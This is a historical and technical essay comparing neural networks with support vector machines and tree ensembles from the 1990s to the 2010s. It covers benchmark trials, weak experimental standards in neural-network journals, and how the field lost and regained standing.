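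Suppose there is a single input, with negative cases at 1 and 2 and positive cases at 6 and 9. The solution is f(x) = 0.5x − 2, which puts the boundary at 4 and the edges of the strip at 2 and 6. Moving the case at 9 to 90 would not change the solution, because only the cases at 2 and 6, the support vectors, determine it.

Real classes overlap, so the full method lets cases fall short at a price. It minimises

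½‖β‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)),

where the constant C sets the price. This is an error term plus the familiar weight-decay penalty. Unlike a network's error, though, the whole expression is convex, so its landscape is a single bowl with no inferior local minima. Two analysts who choose the same C get the same classifier from the same data, wherever their programs start.

So far the boundary is straight. To bend it, the method uses the fact that the best β is a weighted sum of the training cases, which makes the prediction

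f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢᵀx) + β₀,

with αᵢ = 0 for every case that is not a support vector. The inputs enter only through the products xᵢᵀx, and the analyst can replace those with another function, called a kernel. With two inputs, one choice is

(1 + xᵀz)² = 1 + 2x₁z₁ + 2x₂z₂ + x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂.

Up to constant factors, this is the product the analyst would get after adding x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ as extra inputs. If the two original inputs are coded as +1 and −1, x₁x₂ is −1 exactly when they differ, so adding it solves the "exclusive or" problem that the perceptron could not solve. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, a kernel of degree nine corresponds to about 3 × 10²⁰ such terms, but computing it takes 784 multiplications and a ninth power.

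Vapnik's theory gave a reason why a model with 3 × 10²⁰ terms might not overfit, even though the usual reasoning about parameters suggests it should. If the data lie within a sphere of radius R and every point is at least M from the boundary, the VC dimension is at most about R²/M² + 1, regardless of the number of terms. For R = 10 and M = 2, this bound is 26.

The number of support vectors also gives a bound on error, without any theory of dimension. Removing a case that isn't a support vector leaves the boundary where it was, with the removed case still on the correct side, so only support vectors can produce errors in leave-one-out cross-validation. If 50 of 1,000 cases are support vectors, the estimated error is at most 5%. This bound is nearly worthless with noisy data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give an example with heavily overlapping classes where the bound is 62% and the actual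 test error is 29%.

The SVM thus avoided local minima and random starting weights. The data also determined how many support vectors it used, whereas an analyst had to guess the number of a network's hidden units. But choosing C and the kernel still took cross-validation, and rescaling an input still changed the result. Training could also be slow because the kernel has a value for every pair of cases, which means 100 million values for ten thousand cases.

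### Random forests and boosted trees

Tree ensembles addressed a different set of complaints, mostly about preparing the data. To grow a decision tree, a program tries every input and every cut-off, keeps the split that makes outcomes within each of the two groups most alike, and repeats the search within each group. Splitting at an income of 30,000 gives the same groups as splitting at a log income of 10.3, so rescaling an input or taking its log doesn't matter. It also doesn't matter much if someone typed an income of 200,000 as 200 million. When a value is missing, the program can treat "missing" as its own category or use a second input that gives nearly the same split. Irrelevant inputs mostly drop out because they rarely produce the best split.

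Single trees are not very accurate, however, and a small change in the data can alter the first split and everything below it. Leo Breiman's random forest, published in 2001, turns this instability to use. The program grows each tree on a random sample of the cases, drawn with replacement, and considers only a random handful of the inputs at each split. It then averages the trees or lets them vote. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance

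ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

With σ² = 10, ρ = 0.6 and 500 trees, the variance of the average is about 6.0. Restricting the inputs at each split makes the individual trees worse but less correlated. If σ² rises to 12 and ρ falls to 0.2, the variance of the average drops to about 2.4.

Adding trees only reduces this variance, so an analyst can't make a forest worse by growing too many. Each random sample omits about 37% of the cases, and the trees grown without a given case can be used to predict it. The analyst can therefore estimate the forest's test error from a single fit, which was a considerable attraction for someone facing 90 network fits to choose two settings.

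Boosting builds its trees in sequence, each one correcting the sum of those before it. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's version, AdaBoost, gives more weight to the cases that the earlier trees got wrong. Friedman's gradient boosting fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Take four cases with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and outcomes 2, 4, 9 and 13:

- The starting prediction is the mean, 7, which leaves errors of −5, −3, 2 and 6 and a sum of squares of 74.
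- The best single split of those errors is between inputs 2 and 3. The first tree subtracts 4 on the left and adds 4 on the right. The errors become −1, 1, −2 and 2, and the sum of squares falls to 10.
- The next tree splits between inputs 3 and 4 and reduces it to 4.7.

In practice the program adds only a fraction of each tree, perhaps a tenth, and the analyst stops early, as with networks. Boosting also takes gradient steps, but they change the predictions directly instead of the weights inside hidden units. Boosted trees need some tuning, but trees with four to eight end groups usually work well, and the exact number makes little difference. In detecting spam emails, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman got a test error of 8.7% with one carefully pruned tree and 4.5% with boosted trees.

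### The Statlog trials

The first large comparison, Statlog, came too early to include support vector machines or tree ensembles. This European Community project ran about 20 procedures on about 20 datasets from banking, medicine, industry and image analysis. Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor (1994) reported the results in *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*. Experimenters could tune a method only on the training data, and in the first phase a less expert user at another site repeated their work.

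Two of the larger datasets show how much the ranking depended on the problem. In one, the task was to sort 5,000 customers of a British company into good and bad credit risks after training on 15,000. In the other, it was to read 9,000 German postal digits after training on 9,000, with each image reduced to 16 numbers:

| Method | Credit: error (%) | Credit: training (minutes) | Digits: error (%) | Digits: training (minutes) |
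|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation network | 2.3 | 99 | 8.0 | 482 |
| Projection pursuit | 2.0 | 466 | 10.4 | 325 |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 2.2 | 3 | 14.9 | 13 |
| Linear discriminant | 3.3 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 1 |
| Quadratic discriminant | 5.0 | 1 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 8.8 | 2,070 | 4.7 | 37 |

Nicolaus Copernicus University's *Statlog Datasets*, a web page that collects such results, warns that even Statlog gives single numbers without standard deviations. A rough standard error, estimated from the size of the test set, is about 0.2 percentage points for the network on the credit data, so the three best methods there are practically tied. On the digits it is about 0.3 points, which is too small to explain the gaps between methods.

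The network did respectably in both columns of the table, which no other method quite managed. But a bank could have got the tree's 2.2% in three minutes, with rules its staff could read. The credit data also favoured trees, because a human expert had assigned the classes from the same seven measurements, and people tend to make such decisions one question at a time. Projection pursuit, the statisticians' near-equivalent of a network, tied for first place on the credit data but took almost eight hours.

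Michie and colleagues concluded that "with care, neural networks perform very well" and that they gave the best or nearly the best predictions in almost all cases. That verdict was too generous to the network trained by ordinary backpropagation, which ranked in the top five on only four of 22 datasets. DIPOL92, the program that did best in the neural group, ranked in the top five on twelve. It fits a flat boundary between each pair of classes and then adjusts the boundaries by gradient steps. Michie and colleagues conceded that it could equally have been grouped with the statistical methods.

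The verdict did not hold on three datasets where some errors were penalized more than others. On 270 heart patients and on 1,000 German loan applicants, the network had a higher average penalty than a rule that gave everyone the same answer. Logistic regression did much better on both.

The book criticizes networks more bluntly for being inconvenient to use. Users had to choose the layers, hidden units and starting weights, often laboriously, and when training went wrong they had little information about why. The book also describes an earlier comparison by Ripley, on where tsetse flies live, in which he recorded the "degree of frustration" involved in getting each method to work. Networks did badly on this measure because they were sensitive to their settings and slow to converge.

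### A tie on handwritten digits

Digits suited networks better, and by 1998 researchers had a much larger collection of them, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun's group published a long table of results. LeNet-5, a larger descendant of the 1989 convolutional network, and an SVM with a degree-nine polynomial kernel both had a test error of 0.8%. A boosted combination of slightly smaller convolutional networks had 0.7%, and a nearest-neighbour method that allowed for small shifts and rotations had 1.1%.

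On 10,000 test cases, an error rate of 0.8% is 80 mistakes and 0.7% is 70. The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, or ten mistakes, so the top three are indistinguishable. The true uncertainty is larger because the competitors had seen the test results while improving their methods.

This tie probably helped the reputation of SVMs more than that of networks. LeNet-5's design drew on years of work on images. A polynomial kernel does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, so rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would leave each product xᵢᵀx, and therefore the classifier, unchanged. The SVM's trainers had supplied some knowledge of images by adding shifted copies of digits, but this was a small addition to a general-purpose method. If such a method could match the best specialised network on the problem the network was designed for, the case for designing networks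 looked weak.

### The NIPS 2003 challenge

Five years later a network won a contest that seemed designed for its rivals. Isabelle Guyon, one of the inventors of the SVM, organised it with three colleagues for a workshop at the NIPS conference. As Guyon, Gunn and colleagues report in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, 78 research groups took part over 13 weeks and made 1,863 trial submissions. The five problems all had two classes and a great many inputs:

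| Dataset | Subject | Inputs | Meaningless inputs (%) | Training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Mass spectrometry | 10,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Dexter | Text | 20,000 | 50 | 300 |
| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50 | 800 |
| Gisette | Digits | 5,000 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Madelon | Artificial | 500 | 96 | 2,000 |

The organisers had added the meaningless inputs, which were random numbers that resembled the real measurements. They also hid what the data were about, so nobody could build in knowledge of the subject as LeCun had done. Entrants could check their predictions against a validation set during the contest, but the final ranking used a separate test set whose answers they had never seen.

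The organisers surveyed 19 leading entrants, of whom 12 used kernel methods, including eight who used SVMs. Yi-Wei Chen and Chih-Jen Lin of National Taiwan University first tried several ways of choosing inputs, because an SVM does not directly show which ones matter. They report in *Combining SVMs with Various Feature Selection Strategies* that they came third as a group.

Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won by first cutting the inputs to a few hundred at most, using simple significance tests or combining inputs that varied together. They then fitted Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights. Each input had its own penalty, set from the data, which could be strong enough to remove that input from the model. They combined these networks with Dirichlet diffusion trees, another of Neal's inventions, which arrange the cases in a hierarchy of similarity.

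In the first final ranking, their best entry had an average error of 6.8%, with both classes weighted equally, while the best entry from any other group had 9.1%. The win was due mostly, but not entirely, to the networks. Neal's entries that used only Bayesian neural networks had errors between 8.2% and 8.4%, still ahead of every other group. The diffusion trees also used the unlabelled test cases, which the rules allowed but few other entrants tried. A week later, after the organisers released the validation answers as extra training data, the best entry using only neural networks had an error of 7.1%, and the best rival had 7.8%.

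Neal and Zhang came first on Arcene, Dexter and Dorothea, the three problems with the fewest training cases. Anyone who judged a model by its number of parameters would have expected the opposite. Guyon and colleagues concluded that nonlinear methods need not overfit, even when inputs outnumber cases by orders of magnitude, provided the analyst constrains them adequately.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wanted to know which part of the winning method had mattered. For their textbook, Nicholas Johnson ran several methods on the five datasets, using the inputs that had passed the significance tests, and compared them with Neal and Zhang's networks. A rank of 1 would mean the lowest error on every problem:

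| Method | Average rank | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks | 1.5 | 384 |
| Random forests | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Boosted trees | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Bagged neural networks | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Boosted neural networks | 3.8 | 9.4 |

The bagged networks had the same two hidden layers, of 20 and 8 units, as the Bayesian ones. Johnson trained them in the ordinary way, and they came fourth, so using a network was not enough to win the contest. Neal's slow exploration of the weights helped the Bayesian networks do better.

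Irrelevant inputs also hurt ordinary networks. When Johnson gave every method only the inputs that the Bayesian networks had identified as useful, boosted networks rose to an average rank of 2.2, just behind the Bayesian networks at 1.6. The comparison wasn't fair, because the inputs had been chosen using one of the methods being compared, but it suggests that plain networks suffered more from poor input selection than from a poor model.

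Random forests, run with the program's default settings, took a two-hundredth of the time that Bayesian neural networks did, and several of the differences in error were too small to be statistically significant. Most analysts with a deadline would have chosen random forests, and it would be hard to fault that choice.

### Ten methods on equal terms

By the middle of the decade, researchers had strong opinions about these methods but had run few broad tests of them. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia study, asked in the abstract of a talk, *Which Supervised Learning Method Works Best for What?*, whether SVMs had replaced neural networks or whether networks were still the best models for regression. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) complained in *An empirical comparison of supervised learning algorithms* that the last comprehensive evaluation had been Statlog.

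Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compared ten methods on 11 two-class problems, with 5,000 training cases for each, and tried many settings of every method. They scored the results on eight measures, including accuracy, the ranking of cases, and the quality of the predicted probabilities. Some methods rank cases well but give distorted probabilities. For example, a boosted model might give a probability of 0.7 to each case in a group where 90% turn out to be positive. They therefore also tested each method after correcting its probabilities with a curve fitted from its scores to the observed frequencies.

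With the correction, boosted trees came first overall. Random forests were a close second, followed by bagged trees, SVMs and neural networks. Single trees, logistic regression and naive Bayes (a simple method that treats the inputs as independent within each class) were well behind. Networks ranked fifth of ten, within the leading group and one place behind SVMs, which were supposed to have replaced them.

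Neural networks also had one practical advantage. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, the same two researchers found that networks and bagged trees produced well-calibrated probabilities without correction, whereas boosted trees pushed their predictions away from 0 and 1. Calibration would matter to a doctor or lender who needs to estimate a risk, not just get a yes or no.

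The order changed when the problems had many more inputs. Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008), in *An empirical evaluation of supervised learning in high dimensions*, were surprised to find that random forests did consistently well whatever the number of inputs. In this broad test, ordinary neural networks came second on average, ahead of boosted trees and SVMs, four years before the ImageNet result.

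### What "off-the-shelf" meant

If accuracy was so similar, convenience could decide the matter. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman define an off-the-shelf method as one that an analyst can apply directly to the data, without much time spent on preparing them or on careful tuning. Their textbook rates the main methods on nine qualities. For four of the five methods, the ratings are:

| Quality | Neural networks | SVMs | Single trees | Nearest neighbours and kernel smoothers |
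|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling mixed types of data | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Handling missing values | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| Robustness to outliers in the inputs | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| Indifference to transformations such as logarithms | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Computing time with many cases | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Coping with irrelevant inputs | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
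| Using weighted sums of inputs | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Interpretability | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Predictive power | Good | Good | Poor | Good |

The table shows why someone with a messy customer database would start with trees. Their one serious weakness was low accuracy. Boosting largely fixed this and kept most of their other advantages, though boosted trees were somewhat slower and harder to interpret than single trees.

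The table gives no reason to prefer an SVM to a network, because the two have identical marks in every row. It omits the SVM's real advantages, which were a single best solution, no random starting weights, and fewer settings to choose. These mattered to people fitting models and to theorists, who could prove things about an SVM's solution that they could not prove about the weights at which backpropagation stopped.

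The ratings are judgments by experienced users, and other experienced users disagreed with some of them. Patel (2003), in an MIT course handout titled *Comparison of Data Mining techniques*, also rates networks as accurate, hard to interpret, slow to train and laborious to tune. But he considers them fairly robust to outliers, and thinks they need little effort in choosing and transforming the inputs, since hidden units can construct transformations.

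### How fair the tests were

Uneven tuning probably made networks look somewhat worse than they were. Michie and colleagues warned that a result in Statlog depended on the method, the program, and "the skill of the user in coaxing the best out of the technique". For example, they thought the backpropagation network should have done better than its 8.0% error on their digit data, and suspected a local minimum or too little training time. Using all 256 pixels took more than two days of computing. Another researcher, Kressel, had already trained a network on the full images and got 1.9% error, about the same as nearest neighbour with 2.0%.

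Slow training also made networks harder to tune. In the 482 minutes that the digit network needed, an experimenter could have fitted the decision tree 37 times with different settings. A test that gave each method equal computing time would therefore have shown what a busy analyst could expect, but it would have underrated networks. SVM results also depended on tuning. Guyon and colleagues noticed that several groups in 2003 had got significantly different results with the same classifier, and they attributed this partly to the choice of settings. The 2006 comparison is the best evidence of how the methods compare when well tuned, because the same people tuned all ten thoroughly. Networks did well in that comparison but did not come first.

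Small datasets are a less convincing explanation for networks' poor results. Networks lost to logistic regression on data from 270 heart patients, as a statistician would expect, but Neal and Zhang used them to beat everyone else on a problem with 100 training cases. A network could do very well on little data with enough computing and an expert user, but in this case the expert had written the software and spent a decade on the method.

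Small datasets hid how the methods would behave on large ones. The 2006 comparison used 5,000 cases per problem, even though one of its sources had more than 500,000. An SVM's kernel has a value for each pair of cases, so a million cases make a trillion values. A hundredfold increase in data multiplies the number of kernel values by ten thousand, while a network's work per pass grows only a hundredfold. The textbook rates both methods "poor" for computing time with many cases, so its ratings don't show this difference.

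## How weak evidence and peer review lowered the field's standing

By 2006, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil had shown that well-tuned networks were among the best methods. Ten years earlier, the neural-network journals contained little evidence of that kind. Many of their practical articles proposed a new training method but gave few reasons to believe that it worked.

For *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, the Karlsruhe computer scientist Lutz Prechelt (1996) went through 414 articles that four leading journals had published in 1993 and 1994, and picked out the 190 that were mainly about learning algorithms for practical use. He then counted the problems used to test each article's algorithm. He called a problem real if the data were actual measurements, realistic if they came from a plausible simulation, such as the physics of a robot arm,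 and artificial if they came from a simple formula.

| What the article contained | Share of the 190 articles (%) |
|---|---|
| No experiment at all | 3 |
| No comparison with a known algorithm | 33 |
| Neither a real nor a realistic problem | 29 |
| No real problem | 65 |
| More than one real problem | 8 |
| More than three real problems | 0 |

Prechelt also checked whether each article used at least two real or realistic problems and at least one rival algorithm. He called this standard very modest, yet 78% of the 190 articles failed it. His preliminary report, *A Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (1994), covered 113 articles from two of the journals and gave a failure rate of 82%. Twenty of those 113 articles used the "exclusive or" problem, which had exposed the perceptron's limits in 1969, or its extension to more inputs.

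Testing an algorithm on a single data set is risky because a good result may be due to luck. Suppose 20 groups each invent an algorithm whose true error rate is 10%, and each group tests its own on 200 new cases. The standard error of each result is about two percentage points, so the luckiest group will typically report an error rate of about 6%. If only that group publishes, readers will learn of an improvement that does not exist. Testing the algorithm on a second data set would probably show that the improvement was due to chance.

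Prechelt classified the articles alone and expected some mistakes. But he left out borderline articles and short notes to be fair to the field, and a few misclassified articles would hardly change a figure of 78%. The survey is much weaker as evidence that neural-network researchers were worse at testing their ideas than other computer scientists. In an earlier study of computer science publications, Prechelt and three colleagues had found that one of the four journals, *Neural Computation*, gave far more space than average to experiments. Other computer scientists may well have tested their ideas even less.

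The survey also qualifies Breiman's praise of neural-network practitioners for judging methods by their accuracy. The people he had met worked on speech and handwriting, where shared data sets existed. Prechelt noted that in other areas, articles rarely reported directly comparable results on the same problem. A statistician who knew the field only from its journals would have thought less of it than Breiman did.

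### Forecasts and cancer studies

Statisticians in applied fields made similar complaints. Chris Chatfield, a specialist in time series at the University of Bath, asked in the title of a 1993 editorial whether networks were a "forecasting breakthrough or passing fad". He was wary of people's large claims for them and wanted fair comparisons with established methods.

Julian Faraway and Chatfield published such a comparison in 1998, in "Time series forecasting with neural networks". They compared various networks with two standard methods on a famous series, the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, which grows steadily and peaks every summer. Holt–Winters updates its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern each month. Box–Jenkins predicts each change from earlier changes and forecasting errors.

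The fitting program sometimes failed to converge or stopped at a local minimum, and a network that fitted the past well could forecast badly, because the networks had many weights relative to the amount of data. A network that takes the previous 13 months as inputs and has four hidden units has 4 × 14 + 5 = 61 weights. If the analyst keeps the last year back for testing, only 119 months remain that have 13 months before them. The usual Box–Jenkins model for this series has two coefficients besides the noise variance.

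Faraway and Chatfield thought that building a good network took ordinary modelling skill, such as choosing which earlier months to use as inputs, and that it was unwise to run one blindly as a black box. They did not conclude that networks were useless. Their test put networks at a disadvantage because it used a single short series, which Box and Jenkins had used to illustrate their own method. But the criticism about modelling skill was fair, because people were promoting networks as a way to avoid modelling decisions.

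Forecasters were still complaining about the evidence in the late 2010s. *Neural nets vs. regression models* quotes a group of forecasting researchers who could not replicate a network result published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2017. They asked for more information, then wrote to the editor-in-chief, who referred them to the other author, but that author never replied. The group also found no studies that compared machine-learning forecasts with the alternatives, so they began one. By then, networks had started to do better in open contests. In 2018 the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, was won by a hybrid of a recurrent network and exponential smoothing, the family that includes Holt–Winters.

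In 2000, the statisticians Guido Schwarzer, Werner Vach and Martin Schumacher examined cancer studies from 1991 to 1995 in "On the misuses of artificial neural networks for prognostic and diagnostic classification in oncology". Vach had earlier complained that networks lacked reproducibility. The three found that researchers often underestimated their networks' error rates, fitted implausible curves to small samples, did not report the size of their networks, and compared them with weak statistical methods or with none.

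Survival times caused the worst trouble. Suppose that half of all patients with some cancer die within five years. A hospital has 100 patients who enrolled long ago, of whom 50 died within five years, and 100 who enrolled two years ago, of whom 20 have died so far. Training a network to predict "dead or alive at five years" requires a five-year outcome for each patient, but the outcome isn't yet known for the 80 recent patients who are still alive. If the researcher drops them, 70 of the remaining 120 patients have died, or 58%. If the researcher counts them as survivors, 70 of 200 have died, or 35%. Both figures are wrong, and the network will learn whichever the researcher chose. The regression model that David Cox published in 1972 avoids the problem because it uses each patient's record for as long as the patient was followed.

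Schwarzer and his colleagues concluded that there was not yet any evidence that neural networks had brought real progress to the diagnosis and prognosis of cancer. This conclusion counted against the studies more than the model, since a researcher could have handled the unfinished records properly and still used a network. But a hospital statistician reading the article in 2000 had little reason to separate the model from the studies that used it.

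### An unlucky word in a title

Neural networks were also losing favour among machine-learning researchers. The best-known evidence is *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt. They wrote that networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They added that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS had pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Submissions were more likely to be accepted if their titles mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks (which link variables in a diagram of probabilities) or variational methods (a way of approximating difficult probabilities).

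Writers on the history of deep learning often repeat this claim, which is striking for a conference called Neural Information Processing Systems, but the evidence is second-hand. Simard and his co-authors gave no figures and cited no document, so readers can't tell how strong the correlation was or how many titles it was based on. They also had a case to make, since they wanted engineers to return to neural networks.

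There are some reasons to believe them anyway. The call for papers from NIPS (2000) names Tom Dietterich as programme chair, and he or his committee would have had the titles of the rejected papers. John Platt co-authored a paper at that conference, so he could easily have heard the remark there. He also wasn't hostile to the methods competing with neural networks, as he had invented one of the most widely used algorithms for training SVMs.

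The accepted papers allow a partial check. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2000* lists 152 of them. One has "neural networks" in its title and another has "neural nets", while nine have "support vector" or "SVM". These counts are consistent with a bias against neural networks, but they can't confirm it without the rejected titles. If the conference accepted a third of submissions, two acceptances from six submissions would be the expected result, while two from 30 would be far below the expected ten.

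The list also shows that the conference still accepted papers by people who worked on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote three of them and Yoshua Bengio two. One of Bengio's, "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", described a network that predicts the next word of a text. The paper later became a landmark in the history of language models. Rich Caruana had a paper on overfitting in neural nets. Several other accepted papers described some kind of network under a different name.

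Even a strong correlation would not prove that reviewers were prejudiced. Authors who put "neural networks" in a title in 2000 may have been the ones still writing the kind of article that Prechelt had criticised, which tested a network on one artificial problem and compared it with no rival method. Reviewers who judged each paper purely on its evidence would then have rejected more of these papers. But reviewers who had read many weak papers on networks might also have started to expect weak work, and judged good papers too harshly. Both explanations predict the same correlation, and both probably contributed to it.

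A good result was not enough to restore the reputation of neural networks. Simard and his colleagues described a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.4% on the standard 10,000 test digits, the lowest they knew of. The best SVM in their table had an error rate of 0.6%. They thought research on neural networks had slowed because people believed that training them took "arcane black magic".

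### Two bets at Bell Laboratories

The rivalry between networks and SVMs began among colleagues. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that Vladimir Vapnik, Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Corinna Cortes were all in Larry Jackel's group at Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, and describes it as stimulating and competitive. She had been comparing networks with kernel methods since 1989. In 1995, Jackel and Vapnik co-authored the comparison of digit classifiers by LeCun and colleagues.

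In March 1995, Jackel and Vapnik made two bets, each for a fancy dinner, and LeCun signed as a witness. In the first, Jackel bet Vapnik that by March 2000 people would understand quantitatively why large networks trained on large data sets work reasonably well, with clear conditions and bounds. In the second, Vapnik bet Jackel that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use networks essentially like those of 1995.

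Both men's predictions were wrong. Bartlett's 1998 bound, based on the size of the weights, was much too loose to count as the understanding Jackel had in mind. And in 2005 people were still using networks much like those of 1995, such as Simard's record-breaking digit reader, which closely resembled LeCun's.

The two bets were about separate questions that critics of neural networks often treated as one. Vapnik was right that the theory would not arrive in time, but wrong that engineers would therefore give up the method. The first bet was the important one for people who wanted to prove theorems, and the SVM was clearly the better subject for them, while a bank that wanted to read cheques only had to care about the second.

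Hinton showed the signed document to students in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his online course, as an example of how wrong people had been. He said that serious machine-learning researchers had abandoned backpropagation in the 1990s, and that the popular explanation for this was largely mistaken. He thought the real reasons were that computers were too slow and data sets too small. If he was right, a researcher who tried a network in 1998, found it no better than an SVM and dropped it had judged the available evidence correctly. The mistake was to assume that the result would still hold with a thousand times as much computing.

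### Rejected papers and Canadian money

For researchers who kept working on neural networks, the loss of standing mostly affected their papers, students and grants. Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* quotes Bengio recalling that research on networks was very difficult in the late 1990s and early 2000s. He said he had to "twist [his] students' arms" to get them to work on networks, because they were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers. Doctoral students need publications to get jobs, so this fear could shrink the field even if reviewers were less hostile than the students believed.

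Some of the money that kept the work going came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays for researchers at different universities to meet and collaborate. In 2004 it started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it, and LeCun and Bengio were members. On his website, LeCun mentions an exchange between Hinton and Radford Neal during Neal's talk at a 2004 CIFAR workshop, which supports that start date. Neal had won the NIPS feature selection challenge a few months before.

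The programme's budget mattered mainly because it let members meet regularly, compare results and review one another's ideas without first having to persuade a sceptical committee that neural networks were worth discussing. In 2007 several of them proposed a workshop on deep learning for that year's NIPS. By their account, the organisers rejected it, so they held an unofficial satellite meeting in Vancouver at the same time, with CIFAR's help.

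The evidence that the workshop proposal was rejected out of hostility comes from the people who submitted it, and conferences turn down many workshops for lack of space. Still, the episode shows that by 2007 enough people cared about the subject to attend an unofficial meeting on it. Two years later, NIPS had an official workshop on deep learning for speech recognition.

Computer vision researchers were harder to persuade. In early 2012, reviewers for CVPR, the field's main conference, rejected a paper from LeCun's laboratory at New York University. The paper described a convolutional network that labels every pixel of a photograph with a category, such as road, sky or building. It reported record accuracy on some standard data sets, and the system was much faster than its competitors. LeCun wrote to the organisers that he would stop submitting to vision conferences because their reviewers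 were too likely to be "clueless or hostile" towards his kind of method. The letter soon circulated online.

The letter is angry and comes from an interested party, but this case is stronger than the one about the workshop. Vision researchers had shared data sets with agreed scoring rules, and the paper did well on them, so Prechelt's complaint did not apply. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the work that same year, which suggests that the earlier rejection was partly due to the habits of vision researchers. They had spent years designing image features by hand and wanted to know why a method worked as well as whether it did. The ImageNet contest took place a few months later.

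### How complete the exile was

Many writers have used episodes like these to tell a story in which a few stubborn researchers were dismissed for decades before being proved right. Sources do not agree well on when neural networks fell out of favor. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says they were out of academic fashion by the 1990s. Simard and his colleagues, writing much closer to the events, put the fall in the late 1990s. Thomas Haigh, the historian who wrote the column on AI's winter for Communications of the ACM, was a student at Manchester in the mid-1990s and remembers networks as new and exciting. The university added them to its second-year courses, and in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave them one of the 27 chapters in what became the standard textbook on artificial intelligence.

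Neural networks' reputation seems to have been lowest, at least among machine-learning researchers, from the late 1990s to the late 2000s. Other areas of artificial intelligence had also become unfashionable. According to Haigh, combined attendance at the main artificial-intelligence conferences fell sharply after 1986 and kept falling until about 1999. A researcher who struggled to get a grant for neural networks in 1995 might have found it no easier to get one for expert systems, the rule-based programs that had drawn much of the money in the 1980s.

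Meanwhile, companies kept using neural networks. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built Bell Laboratories' digit recognition into its commercial cheque-reading machines, and two years later the designers reported that the system was reading several million cheques a day. Yaeger's *Neural networks provide robust character recognition for Newton PDAs* describes how Apple combined a network with a search over possible letters and words so that its pocket computers could read hand-printed English. Microsoft's researchers wrote their 2003 paper with faxes, scanned documents and handwriting on tablet computers in mind. In speech recognition, Hervé Bourlard and others had combined networks with hidden Markov models, the standard statistical models of how one sound follows another, and a minority of laboratories continued to work with these hybrids.

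These were narrow uses, and most of them involved reading characters. Haigh himself, following the journalist Cade Metz, describes networks as marginal until the 2010s. But some people were still using them to handle millions of payments a day, and they were plainly practical for a company with enough data, enough engineers and one valuable task. They had, however, lost their reputation as a general tool and as a subject on which a young researcher could build a career.

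Accounts of neural networks' exclusion also tend to merge two separate disputes. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) describe a long conflict between "connectionists", who worked on networks, and a "symbolic" camp that wanted to program computers with logic and explicit knowledge. They write that the symbolic camp long mocked and ostracised the connectionists. That conflict fits the 1970s and 1980s, when networks disappeared from artificial-intelligence textbooks, but it does not explain why networks were rejected in the late 1990s, when the reviewers who preferred SVMs also fitted models to data and had no particular attachment to logic.

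Cardon and his colleagues measured the rise and fall of connectionist and symbolic artificial intelligence by counting citations in the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications. Their search in February 2018 found 106,278 connectionist publications and 65,522 symbolic ones. The connectionist terms included "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network", and the symbolic terms included "expert system" and "logic programming". Neither list included support vector machines, random forests or boosting, so the figures can't show how networks fared against the methods that replaced them at NIPS. The figures also give a theoretical breakthrough the same weight as a routine article, such as one on predicting the strength of concrete with a small network, and engineers kept writing routine articles while networks were out of favor.

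The remaining difficulty is that the main accounts come from the people who turned out to be right. KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015) reports an interview at NIPS in 2014 in which Hinton, Bengio and LeCun discussed the neural-network winter. By then they were among the most celebrated people at the conference. They had known one another for decades, so their recollections support one another but are not independent. LeCun had spent a year as a researcher with Hinton in Toronto before he went to Bell Laboratories, where he later worked with Bengio.

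Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran another neural-network group in Lugano, Switzerland, made this objection forcefully in 2015. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he complained that the three CIFAR-funded collaborators cited each other heavily and failed to credit earlier inventors. "Conspiracy" was their own joking name for themselves. Schmidhuber also had an interest in the matter, since he had supervised Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis on vanishing gradients and thought his own group's work deserved more recognition. His complaint was about credit, not unfair reviewing, but it is a reminder that network research also continued in places the Canadian story leaves out.

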